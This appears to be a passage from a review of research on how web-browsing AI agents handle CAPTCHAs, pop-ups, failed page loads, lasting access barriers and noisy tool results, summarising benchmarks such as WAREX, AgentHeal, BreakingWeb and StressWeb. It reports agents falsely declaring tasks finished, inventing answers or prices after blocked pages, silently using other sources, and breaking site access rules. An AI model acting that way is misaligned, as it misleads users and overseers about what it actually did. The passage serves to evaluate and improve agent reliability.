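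These counts are approximate because the types overlap and change with the number of groups the researchers ask for. A second sorting tool found 29 cases of blocked access in the same feedback, using a broader definition that included messages that a site was limiting requests. In one such case, an agent looking for Amazon's list of best-selling fiction got a "Throttling error". It refreshed the page and tried to extract the list again, but the error remained.

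Anupam and colleagues studied two of these problems further. On 220 tasks involving a travel site that reliably showed a CAPTCHA, the models mostly looked for another route to the same site or switched to a different one. For consent banners, the researchers used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. A language model then read the logs. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

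| Model | Noticed a banner | Closed it | Declared the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that received no screenshots. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misled users, because it declared tasks complete without realising that a banner was in the way. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the log reader recorded whether the agent said it had succeeded, and nobody checked the headlines it gave. Since a banner need not hide the text from an agent without screenshots, some of the 43 answers may have been correct. In that case, the other models, which received the page's elements as text along with the screenshot, may have given up on tasks they could have finished. If the text was incomplete,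 R1 made up at least part of its answers. Checking the answers against the BBC's pages would have shown whether they were correct.

The other four models noticed most of the banners but closed at most 18% of those they noticed. Newer models probably do better, but pop-ups still troubled the stronger 2025 agents that Xue and colleagues tested. Three of these agents took almost twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

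Switching to another website can count as a success on one benchmark and a failure on another. *ClawBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to apply for a flat through a particular rental site. A verification page blocked the agent, which correctly identified it as bot protection. After several failed attempts, the agent moved to another rental site, where it got no further than the search box. The grader marked the run as a failure, partly because the user had named the site. The original WebVoyager tasks usually imply a site only through the starting address, so an agent can use another one. Akkil and colleagues' revised version counts an answer from the wrong site as a failure.

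Both rules are reasonable for some users. A user who wants the price of a kettle may not care which shop's page it comes from, but a user with a voucher for one shop will. The grader can judge the agent's decision fairly only if the task makes clear whether the shop matters to the user.

### Agents in commercial use

The most detailed evidence from a working business comes from Ant International, a payments company. In *RiskWebWorld*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) took tasks from the company's system for checking merchants, products and shipments, where agents already did the work. They selected 1,070 tasks from more than 10,000 records. For the 443 that came with step-by-step instructions, they added a second version without the instructions, bringing the total to 1,513.

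Chen and colleagues identify three types of disruption on these sites. A *verification barrier* is a CAPTCHA or similar check. An *unpredictable pop-up* might be a consent form or a request to choose a region. A *dynamic content shift* is a change in the page that affects whether the information is available, such as slow loading or a redirect. Chen and colleagues illustrate each type but don't say how many tasks contain it, so readers can't tell from the benchmark which type does the most harm.

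The best models completed about half of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro reached 49.1%, GPT-5.2 48.7% and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B 47.1%, while three of the five models trained specifically to operate screens scored zero. These rates reflect both the disruptions and everything else that makes the tasks hard. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69.8% of the customs tasks, which name the website to use, but only 39.1% of the payment channel tasks, which require the agent to explore several unfamiliar sites. An agent that explores more sites is more likely to meet a broken one, but it also has more evidence to find and combine.

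Chen and colleagues examined failed runs and found that even the strongest models often got stuck when an access restriction, a bot check or a broken page blocked their planned route, and didn't look for another. The company's instructions sometimes supply an alternative. For a task to find a ship's last port and destination, they name one ship-tracking site and a second to try if the first is unavailable. If the search finds nothing, the agent should simplify the ship's name and search once more, then report failure if there is still no result. If one of the two places is missing from the page, it should return an empty value. The version of the task without step-by-step instructions keeps the rule about empty values but doesn't mention the second site.

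The test makes recovery harder by limiting the agent to 20 steps, including reloads and detours, and by ending the run after three failed actions in a row. The 20-step limit is realistic for the company, whose production system uses it, but a home user might let an agent continue for longer.

The benchmark could be easier than the company's daily work because of how its tasks were selected. Chen and colleagues discarded tasks whose answers would soon go out of date and tasks that only a different type of agent had solved. This probably removed some pages that no browsing agent could open.

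### Separating the site's faults from the agent's

Live runs have a major advantage over simulations because the faults are real. These faults occur in natural combinations and include some that a test designer would not have thought of. However, it is difficult to work out why a particular run failed.

*WebFovea* (2026) gives an unusually open breakdown of its results on 100 public tasks on live websites. The agent answered about 55 correctly, counting the best result from several runs. Sixteen sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the website, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Only about seven tasks failed because the agent couldn't use a control or chart or made a wrong decision. Another six involved obstacles such as image CAPTCHAs and pages that draw their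 controls as pictures.

The same runs therefore give different scores depending on which tasks are counted. The agent succeeded on 55% of all tasks, about 65% of those on reachable sites, and about 77% when tasks with doubtful reference answers are also excluded. These figures are rough because some tasks belong to more than one group. The 55% is closest to what a user on that network would have experienced, although a user would not normally get the best of several attempts. The 77% is a better measure of the agent's ability.

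Graders can also make mistakes that favour the agent. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic grader often accepted failed runs because it treated invented statements in the agent's final answer as true. An agent that makes up a price after an error page could therefore score higher than one that reports finding nothing. *CAP* (2026) points out that when graders check answers against the live web, the page may have changed since the agent read it. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer. Storing a screenshot of what the agent saw would help with the problem *CAP* describes.

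Sometimes the testing equipment causes a run to fail. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran more than 24 browsers at once on a server, requests to the model timed out and runs ended early. In a table of results, these runs look the same as runs in which the agent gave up.

Akkil and colleagues tried to separate these causes with rules for their revised WebVoyager. A person may step in when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task needs. Testers may repeat a run if an outage, CAPTCHA or request limit clearly caused the failure, but not if the agent made a mistake or its software crashed. Two people review each result. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent from early 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks, required the agent to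 use the named site and changed the grading, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of broken pages. If anything, allowing repeats should have raised the score by removing some of the failures that broken pages cause.

No one can repeat a live run exactly, because the site's content, its response to the visitor's location and the state of its servers may all have changed. If an agent fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday, the site's owner may have fixed the page, or the agent may have made a better choice. Running two agents at the same time from similar IP addresses reduces the problem, but one of them may still get a verification page that the other doesn't. Experiments such as *WAREX* (2025) avoid much of this uncertainty by causing the failures deliberately.

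## Experiments that make pages fail to load

Researchers can break a page on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and run the same task with and without the fault. Some experiments break the page only briefly, so the agent can reload it and continue. Others block it for the whole task, which leaves the agent to find the information elsewhere or tell the user that it can't.

### Faults from a proxy

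*WAREX* puts a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the websites. Pages are normally encrypted in transit, so a relay can't read them. To get around this, the proxy keeps separate encrypted connections to the agent and the website, and the researchers set up the agent's computer to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy decrypts each response, leaves it unchanged or replaces it with a fault, then encrypts it again and sends it to the agent. This works with any benchmark that an agent reaches over a network, without changing the code of the agent or the benchmark. An earlier prototype, *WABER*, used the same idea to test two agents on WebArena.

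Users of the tool choose which addresses fail and how often, for example on the first visit, on every third visit or at random. The main experiments used three faults:

- *Network error.* The proxy waits ten seconds and then returns an error page instead of the content.
- *Server error.* The proxy returns status code 500, the general code for a fault on the server.
- *Script delay.* The proxy holds back JavaScript files for ten seconds, so the page appears with some images missing and some buttons dead.

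The researchers expected a good agent to reload the page in all three cases, as a person probably would. They used GPT-4o with a different agent program for each benchmark: SteP on 660 WebArena tasks, REAL's demonstration agent on its 112 tasks, and WebVoyager's own agent on its 643. When they ran the tasks through the proxy without injecting faults, success stayed about the same and runs took roughly 10% longer, so the proxy itself doesn't explain the drops in success.

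The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed. The columns marked "told to refresh" come from a second set of runs with an extra instruction.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

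Without the instruction, network errors wiped out 70% of the successes on WebArena, 74% on REAL and 95% on WebVoyager.

The agents failed in different ways. On WebArena, network errors shortened the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent reported that the task was infeasible. The cost per task fell by 71%, so a developer who tracked only speed and cost would have seen an improvement.

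WebVoyager's agent, by contrast, took more steps under network errors. Its average run grew from 17.1 steps to 24.4, out of a maximum of 30. The agent probably kept trying other routes that also failed. *WAREX* suggests instead that it recognised a broken connection and reported the task as infeasible, but early reports would have made the runs shorter. The agent's software sends it to Google after an error or a CAPTCHA, which seems to have worked quite well for server errors. WebVoyager's tasks concern public websites, so an agent that starts again from Google can often find another route to the site. The simulated sites of the other two benchmarks offer no such alternative.

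Slow scripts are harder to notice because the page shows no error message. On WebVoyager, delaying five responses per task had almost no effect, and success rose by 2%. Live sites load so many scripts that five delays rarely matter. WebArena and REAL load fewer, so the same fault did more harm. Agents on these two benchmarks performed worse once delays exceeded 5 seconds, while WebVoyager's agent tolerated delays of up to about 30 seconds. The agents use different software to control the browser and also visit different sites, so the experiment can't show which of these differences explains the results.

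Over the 112 tasks in REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read screenshots, reloaded them 37 times. GPT-OSS, a smaller model that reads only text, reloaded them 15 times. It may have reloaded less often because a missing picture is obvious in a screenshot but may leave no trace in text, although the model's size could also explain the difference.

### What the instruction to refresh changed

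The extra instruction is a single paragraph warning the agent that browsing may involve transient errors, such as slow loading, timeouts and server error codes, and telling it to "use the Refresh command to reload the page rather than using Google". The proxy, faults and model stayed the same, so any gain comes from a change in the agent's behavior.

On WebVoyager, the instruction paragraph raised success under network errors from 2% to 41%, one percentage point below the rate without faults, and brought the average run back to 18 steps. GPT-4o could evidently read an error page, reload it and continue with the task, but it didn't do so by default, perhaps because the agent's software had steered it towards Google. A test without the instruction would have led readers to conclude that the agent lacked this skill.

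The WebArena results support a weaker version of this conclusion. The instruction recovered 39% of the successes lost to network errors and 52% of those lost to server errors. With it, the average run under network errors doubled to 6.4 steps but was still only half as long as a run without faults, so the agent probably still gave up early in many tasks. One sentence about reloading may not be enough to counter whatever else in the agent's instructions encourages it to declare a task infeasible.

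The result on REAL is harder to explain. With the instruction, the average run under network errors grew from 6.3 steps to 19.0, slightly longer than without any fault, yet success went from 4.5% to 3.6%. That is a change from five successes to four in 112 tasks, which could easily be chance. The agent stopped giving up without completing more tasks. Reloads may have used up too many of its 25 steps or set off the fault again. The agent may also have failed to recognise the network error page as a reason to reload, as another model, Qwen2.5-VL, seems to have done. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-VL reloaded 90 times under server errors, so it could clearly use the command, but it reloaded only twice under network errors. GPT-OSS reloaded 107 and 42 times respectively.

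The text of the 2025 *WAREX* preprint gives the gain on WebVoyager under server errors as 0.25%, but its results table shows success rising from 30% to 41%. The table is probably right, because the text elsewhere describes drops by factors of 1.4 and 21 on this benchmark, which match the table's 30% and 2%. *WAREX* appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with an added experiment that trains a model to recover from such failures.

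The instruction also spares the agent from diagnosing the failure, because it says that errors may be temporary and names the remedy, both correctly for this experiment. *I-PTC* (2026), a study of agents that call other programs instead of browsing, uses a stricter set-up in which a chosen call fails the first time and succeeds the next, and nothing in the agent's instructions or documentation mentions failures. The agent has to work out from the error message alone whether to try again.

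### Newer models and temporary faults

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its behavior may not be typical of current agents. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, such as an email service and a shop. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault that a competent user could work around. The grader checks what the site has stored, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success.

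*PrimBench*, the documentation of an earlier version, gives an example of one of these faults. The agent has to star an email, but the server returns a 503 error for the first two attempts and would accept the third. An agent that keeps clicking until the star appears completes the task with two extra clicks. The agent in the example clicks once, reports "Done" although no star has appeared, and scores zero.

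Across all faults, which also include decoy products and misleading messages, the six models' success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. Each model failed on at least 40% of the tasks it had solved on the normal site. People's success rate fell by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, and by 5.7 points when they repeated a task immediately afterwards. The second figure favours people slightly, because the agents had no memory of an earlier attempt.

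Yin and colleagues sort the faults by what the agent must do to recover. In one group, which covers slow responses and some temporary errors, it mainly has to wait or try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on these faults, GPT-5.4 lost 4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 24. The group has only about 25 tasks, so GPT-5.4's loss amounts to a single task. These results suggest that several newer models can cope when they only need to wait. In another group, the agent has to notice that its path is blocked, go back and try a different one. All six models lost between 26 and 38 points on these faults. This group mixes temporary server errors with edit conflicts and planted wrong answers, so its scores don't isolate the effect of a page that fails to load.

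Four of the six models declared nearly every faulty run finished. Across all six, 54% to 85% of the runs that a model declared finished had failed. These rates would probably be lower for visible errors alone. In 504 of the 3,114 faulty runs, the server reported success but saved nothing, which is much harder to spot than a 503 error.

### When to stop reloading

Reloading a page can help only if the fault is temporary. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents that use software tools, classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed. It lists timeouts, dropped connections, temporary request limits and truncated responses as recoverable, but not a suspended account or a changed data format.

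An agent often can't tell from the error code whether a failure is temporary or will last until the task ends. *WAREX* lists codes 429 (too many requests), 502 and 503 among the temporary errors that call for a reload. Liu and colleagues use the same codes in *AgentHeal* for barriers that last until the task ends. The agent therefore has to learn from what happens when it tries again.

Let $q$ be the probability, judged from the first error, that the fault is transient. Suppose that each reload clears a transient fault with probability $s$ and never clears a persistent one. After $n$ failed reloads, the probability that the fault is transient has fallen to

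$$\frac{q(1-s)^n}{q(1-s)^n + (1-q)}.$$

Suppose the page for the invented Alder K2 kettle returns a 503, with a 50% chance that the fault is transient ($q$) and a 70% chance that a reload fixes a transient fault ($s$). The first reload then has a 35% chance of working. If it fails, the chance that the fault is transient drops to 23%, and a second reload has a 16% chance of working. A third has a 6% chance. Each reload takes only one step, so the first two are worth trying, but after that the agent should look elsewhere. For a 404, where $q$ might be 5%, even the first reload has less than a 4% chance. These values are guesses, but the chance of success drops quickly with each failed reload for any fault that usually clears quickly if it clears at all. When the server specifies a wait time, an agent can do better by waiting that long than by reloading immediately.

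Now suppose the user wants to know how much water the kettle holds and gives the agent a link to the manual, but the manufacturer has deleted the page. Every reload returns the same 404, so an agent that reloads ten times uses ten steps and learns nothing that wasn't in the first response. A web archive may have a copy that the agent could reach in a few steps. The refresh instruction from *WAREX* would do harm if the agent applied it to a 404, because it discourages the search that the task requires.

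### Barriers that last

*AgentHeal* is about this second kind of failure. Its barriers fall into nine families, which Liu and colleagues arrange in four groups:

| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Content has changed or moved | Deleted or moved pages; retired versions of a page or data service; pages that still open but no longer have valid data |
| Only the user can open the gate | Checks that the visitor is human; logins |
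| The site restricts access | Paywalls; bans on automated visitors; legal and regional restrictions |
| The service is unavailable | Exhausted request limits and server outages, which together form one family |

The main test uses a sandbox of 161 invented websites, including publishers, shops, a search engine and a web archive. Liu and colleagues wrote 225 requests, 25 for each family, each with a link to a page and a question about its content. They built three versions of the surrounding web for every request. In the first, the linked page opens normally. In the second, a barrier blocks the page, but an acceptable substitute exists somewhere. In the third, the same barrier blocks the page and there is no acceptable substitute. The request is worded identically in all three, so the agent can't tell from the question whether to search for a substitute or give up.

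In the second version, the substitute is deliberately hard to find. The search engine mostly returns look-alikes, pages that resemble the requested source in title or topic but are a different work or have no verifiable origin. The agent has to think of the archive or another specialised service, and the shortest permitted route takes 4.2 steps on average. Each source gives a different answer, except for exact copies, which match the original. For example, a kettle manual might list a capacity of 1.7 litres, an older edition 1.5 and a look-alike 1.8. The grader can then tell where the agent got its answer from the number in its report.

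The definition of success depends on what the agent could have reached. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of reachable copies of the exact version that the user asked for, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of reachable other versions of the same work. A run succeeds under these conditions:

$$\begin{cases}
\text{the answer comes from a copy} & \text{if } \mathcal{C} \neq \varnothing \\
\text{the answer comes from another version, and the agent says so} & \text{if } \mathcal{C} = \varnothing,\ \mathcal{V} \neq \varnothing \\
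\text{the agent gives no answer and correctly names the barrier} & \text{if } \mathcal{C} = \mathcal{V} = \varnothing
\end{cases}$$

The agent must also not break the site's access rules. If an archive has the deleted kettle manual, the agent should answer 1.7 litres. If only the older edition is available, it may answer 1.5 litres as long as it mentions the edition. If it finds only the look-alike, it should say that the manufacturer has removed the manual and that it found no reliable copy. If a login blocks the page and no substitute exists, it should ask the user to sign in.

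When there is no substitute for the broken page, an agent that reports the problem succeeds and one that invents an answer fails, whereas a plain success rate would score both as zero.

Liu and colleagues added 180 barriers from real websites, 20 for each family. They took the barriers from public records, such as dead links that Wikipedia editors had flagged and repositories that GitHub had taken down. They requested each page once in October 2026, recorded the response and replayed it to every agent. This gives every agent the same barrier, which a live test can't guarantee.

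### How agents handled the barriers

Thirteen models took the test, with a limit of 60 steps per run. Average success was 89.4% in the sandbox without barriers, 43.7% in the sandbox with barriers, and 63.4% on the real barriers. The table shows five of them. "Found a source" is the share of runs in which the agent got the answer from an acceptable substitute when one existed, whether or not it described that source properly. "Honest report" is the success rate when no substitute existed.

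| Model | Sandbox, no barrier | Sandbox, barrier | Found a source (sandbox) | Honest report (sandbox) | Real barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 61.1% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 45.3% | 49.4% |
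| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% |

An agent that always stopped at once and named the barrier correctly would score 50% on the sandbox tasks with barriers, because half of them have no acceptable substitute. Eight of the thirteen models scored less than that. Such an agent would be of little use, since it would never find the archived manual, but the comparison shows how much the models lost by answering when they should have stopped.

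Because the two halves are the same size, the success rate on tasks with a substitute can be calculated from the published figures as twice the overall rate minus the honest-report rate. For GPT-6.1-Sol that is $2 \times 55.8 - 78.2 = 33.4\%$, although it got the answer from an acceptable source in 48.7% of those tasks. In the roughly 15% of tasks that make up the difference, it seems to have used another version without saying so, or used one when an exact copy was available. A user who only wants a rough figure might not mind, but one who needs the number from the published edition of a study would be misled.

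Success on working pages was a poor predictor of success on blocked ones. MiniMax-3.1-Flash had the best score without barriers and nearly the worst with them. It found acceptable sources quite often, but when none existed it reported this honestly in only 19% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 had half the recovery rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but about the same overall score, because it reported much more often that it had found nothing. Being better at finding sources evidently doesn't make a model better at judging when to stop. Among the open Qwen models, the 27-billion-parameter version found a source four times as often as the 8-billion-parameter version (45.8% against 11.1%) but reported honestly somewhat less often (54.2% against 61.8%).

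Tasks without barriers typically took 3 to 5 steps, and those with a hidden substitute took 7 to 26, depending on the model. Most models used even more steps when no substitute existed, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged over 37. Some of these extra steps are reasonable, because an agent has to search before it can say that no substitute exists. But GPT-6.1-Sol stayed below ten steps on both kinds of blocked task, found acceptable sources nearly as often as DeepSeek and reported honestly more often, so most of DeepSeek's extra steps achieved very little.

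The models did better on the real barriers mainly because substitutes were easier to find. Average recovery was 70.1%, twice the sandbox figure, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 95.5%. Searching for the title of a real paywalled article often leads straight to a free copy, whereas the sandbox's search engine lists look-alikes first. For research articles and deleted web pages, the real-barrier results are probably closer to what a user would see. But they have no matching runs without a barrier, so GPT-6.1-Sol's fall from 95.6% to 86.2% can't be used to measure the barriers' effect. Agents also broke access rules more often on the real sites than in the sandbox.

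Written guidance helped, as it did in *WAREX*. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a list of access rules and a checklist for its final report. The model's success rate with barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, its recovery rate from 52.0% to 62.7%, and its honest-report rate from 68.4% to 82.7%. Running the model inside Claude Code, a ready-made agent program from Anthropic, raised the success rate only to 59.8%.

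Part of this gain may come from clearer reports. The checklist tells the agent to state what blocked the page, describe every substitute and mark a task as infeasible or as needing the user, all of which the grader checks for. Success also rose on tasks without barriers, from 92.9% to 96.9%, although the agent had nothing to recover from. But better wording alone can't explain the higher recovery rate, which measures whether the agent reached an acceptable source. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, like GPT-4o on WebVoyager, had some ability that it didn't use by default. Even with the guidance, its score remained 26 points below its score on working pages. Liu and colleagues tested the guidance on only this model.

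Newer models tended to score higher on Liu and colleagues' overall measure, which combines success with and without barriers, recovery, reliability and efficiency. The correlation between score and release date was 0.69. With only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the correlation is fairly clearly positive but could be weak or strong. Older small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 account for some of the trend. Most of the recent models are cheaper versions rather than their makers' strongest, so the best agents of late 2026 may well do better than any in the table.

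### From injected faults to ordinary browsing

In all of these experiments the researchers decided how often pages fail. Every blocked request in *AgentHeal* meets a barrier on the first page the agent opens, which says nothing about how often that happens to a user. If a fraction $f$ of a user's tasks meet a comparable failure, the expected success rate is

$$(1-f)\,s_{\text{clean}} + f\,s_{\text{fault}},$$

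where the two rates come from the experiment and $f$ has to come from somewhere else. For GPT-6.1-Sol in the sandbox, the rates are 95.6% and 55.8%. If 6% of tasks meet a barrier, which is about the share of runs that ended at a verification page or refusal in Pham-Dinh and colleagues' live tests, the agent loses 2.4 points overall. If half of all tasks do, it loses about 20. The same experiment is consistent with a minor nuisance and with a serious defect.

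The mixture of faults matters as much as their number. *AgentHeal* weights each family of faults equally, although deleted pages are surely more common than legal takedowns, and it makes half of the blocked sandbox tasks unrecoverable by design. Liu and colleagues chose its real barriers from lists of known failures, so those don't show how often barriers occur either. Injected faults also occur one at a time, while real ones tend to cluster by site.

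The share of natural failures that clear on a reload is the least known quantity, and neither the crawls nor the live tests measured it. This share determines whether an instruction like the one in *WAREX* helps an agent more often than it wastes the agent's time. To measure it, whenever a page fails during a live run, researchers could request it again after a few seconds, a minute and an hour, and record when it loads.

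## Experiments that add noise to pages and tool results

A page can load normally and still contain irrelevant text, hidden elements or buttons that do nothing. Researchers measure the effect of this noise by comparing runs with and without it, as they do for failed page loads. Some noise is clutter that leaves the right answer in place, while other noise makes the page behave unexpectedly, for example when a click has no effect.

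### Altered copies of the same website

Bai and colleagues built StressWeb from 10 invented websites, including a shop, an email service and a ride-hailing service. An automated pipeline generated the sites around 149 tasks, and people corrected the remaining errors. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted every task in one clean setting and six perturbed ones, for a total of 1,043 runs per model. At each step, the model received the page's HTML, screenshots of the current page and the two before it, and a record of its earlier actions. It could take up to 100 steps.

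Scripts test whether the agent passes checkpoints, such as opening the right page or filling in a required field. The main score is the checkpoint pass rate, so an agent gets some credit for a partly finished task.

The DOM noise setting comes closest to messy markup. It splits text into fragments, adds hidden elements and decoys, alters attributes and encodes some of the content. On the page for the invented Alder K2 kettle, it might look like this:

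```
<span id="x7f">$</span><span>4</span><span>9</span>
<span style="display:none">$39</span>
```

A person sees $49, but an agent that reads the HTML has to join the three fragments and work out that the second price isn't shown on the screen.

| Setting | What changes | Average checkpoint pass rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | |
| DOM noise | Split text, hidden and decoy elements, altered attributes | 49.8% | 8% |
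| Failing actions | Some clicks and text entries do nothing | 46.1% | 14% |
| Distorted layout | Elements change size, rotate or move | 45.8% | 15% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 20% |
| Double click, with a notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 42% |
| Double click, without a notice | The same change, unexplained | 26.2% | 51% |

The clean figure is the average of the eight models' scores in the results table, although the preprint's text gives 54.3%. The human testers, computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in all seven settings. They needed 7 steps on the clean sites and about 10 when actions failed or pop-ups appeared. The models averaged 62 steps on the clean sites, so they had difficulty even without noise.

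DOM noise lowered each model's score by 2 to 6 points. The effect may be small because the models also had screenshots, which show a price such as $49 however messy the HTML is. An agent that reads only text has no screenshot to check against, so the same noise might harm it more.

In the setting with failing actions, each action has a 35% chance of doing nothing. An agent that notices and tries again succeeds within two attempts with probability $1-0.35^2 \approx 88\%$, and within three with probability 96%. With 100 steps available, the fault should hardly matter, yet the average fell by 8 points. The same action appeared twice in a row in 83% of these runs, compared with 58% on the clean sites, but agents may not always have noticed which actions had failed.

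In the double-click settings, where repeating a single click has no effect, at least 96% of runs contained repeated actions, and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Repeatedly reloading a deleted page is a similar mistake. The notice on the page helped surprisingly little. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points from it, and GLM-4.6V gained almost nothing. Few real websites require a double click, so these two settings show more about how agents adapt to unexpected behavior than about how they handle corrupted pages.

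### Noise in tool results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to the output of tools in *AgentNoiseBench*. Tools are programs that an agent calls to do things such as look up a reservation or search a set of documents. They studied logs of real interactions and identified five kinds of tool noise: execution failures, incomplete responses, erroneous outputs, misleading signals and redundant information.

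A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues adjusted its instructions, $\theta$, to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent such as OpenAI's o3, on condition that the task stayed solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big)=1$$

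Here $x$ is the original tool result, $\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)$ is the noisy version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how much worse the reference agent $A_{\text{ref}}$ performs. Wang and colleagues then used the same instructions to generate noise for every other model. The solvability rule means that a good enough agent could still complete each task. But because they tuned the noise to harm performance, the results are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of how much performance an agent loses on typical pages.

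The benchmark also has a strict score that requires sound intermediate steps. For a run with steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, it is

$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{task}}(s_T)\prod_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}(s_i),$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the final result is correct and $\mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if a step is valid and consistent with the task. This rules out lucky guesses. However, one bad step reduces the score to zero, even if the agent notices the mistake and corrects it. If 2% of steps go wrong at random, only $0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$ of 30-step runs can pass. The rule therefore penalises long runs, and an agent usually needs extra steps to recover from a fault.

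Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% in relative terms, though this figure seems to include tests with unclear or contradictory user messages as well as tool noise. On search questions, which contain only tool noise, the relative drop was 16.8%. Wang and colleagues may have averaged differently to get that figure, because the average of the published search scores falls from 36.4% to 29.2%, which is 7 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.

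The next table gives the average published scores for each kind of noise, over 16 models for retail and delivery tasks and 14 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The examples come from a request about how many bags a passenger may bring.

| Tool result | Example | Retail | Delivery | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One bag | 72.0% | 48.1% | 34.9% |
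| Redundant | One bag, plus timestamps, a log number and a debugging field | 64.8% | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Misleading | One bag, plus a note that passengers can often bring more | 51.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Erroneous | Three bags | 47.7% | 41.7% | 28.9% |
| Incomplete | One bag, but other details of the booking are missing | 38.8% | 43.1% | 32.9% |
| Execution failure | "Service unavailable", with status code 503 | 31.7% | 20.7% | 20.4% |

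Execution failures reduced successes on retail and delivery tasks by more than half, while redundant text reduced them by 10% and 3%, respectively. The effect of incomplete results varied most. They were nearly as harmful as execution failures in retail but had little effect on HotpotQA, perhaps because an agent can often find a missing fact in another document.

The scores for redundant text look unreliable in two other settings, possibly because of copying errors. On the airline tasks, where redundant text appears to do as much harm as an execution failure, 15 of the 16 scores are identical to those from a separate test of redundant user messages. On the in-store tasks, every model's score with redundant text equals its clean score.

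Most models' performance dropped more when the noise came in the middle of a run than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are cautious at the start and have few choices left by the end, but in the middle they readily accept new information that fits their plan.

### Irrelevant text and error messages

Irrelevant text can harm performance far more than a few extra fields. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 11 datasets. They added random documents, unrelated chat histories and "hard" distractors, which look relevant but don't help. Scores fell by up to 80%, though this is a maximum and isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' averages.

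Giving models more computation at answer time made them perform worse with noise in Lee and colleagues' tests. This may be because reasoning models often mistake noise for an important clue and build a plausible but wrong argument around it, as Wang and colleagues observed. In most settings, these models lost a larger share of their score than models without extended reasoning. A model with a high starting score can still come out ahead after a large relative drop. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 61% on the customer service tasks with tool noise, the highest of any model.

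Long inputs can cause mistakes by themselves. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long inputs, an agent looking for certain products in a shop's catalogue fetches the first 100, finds no match and stops. The output is so long that the agent wrongly assumes it has seen the whole catalogue. Another agent reads a measurement of 1.61 and later records it as 2.46. Menus and advertisements on a shopping page could cause similar mistakes just by making the input longer, even if the agent never confuses them with the product.

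None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stack trace on an otherwise intact page. The closest is the redundant text in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but its debugging field reads "OK", which doesn't suggest an error. A real trace might contain "TypeError" a few lines below a correct price. The agent could ignore it as clutter or take it as a sign that the whole page has failed, and the benchmark found very different effects for clutter and for signs of failure. A direct test would run the same page with and without a trace, placing it sometimes in the reviews and sometimes in the price box. It would also have to count how often the agent rejected a correct price, since that is also a failure.

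### Changes in appearance and content

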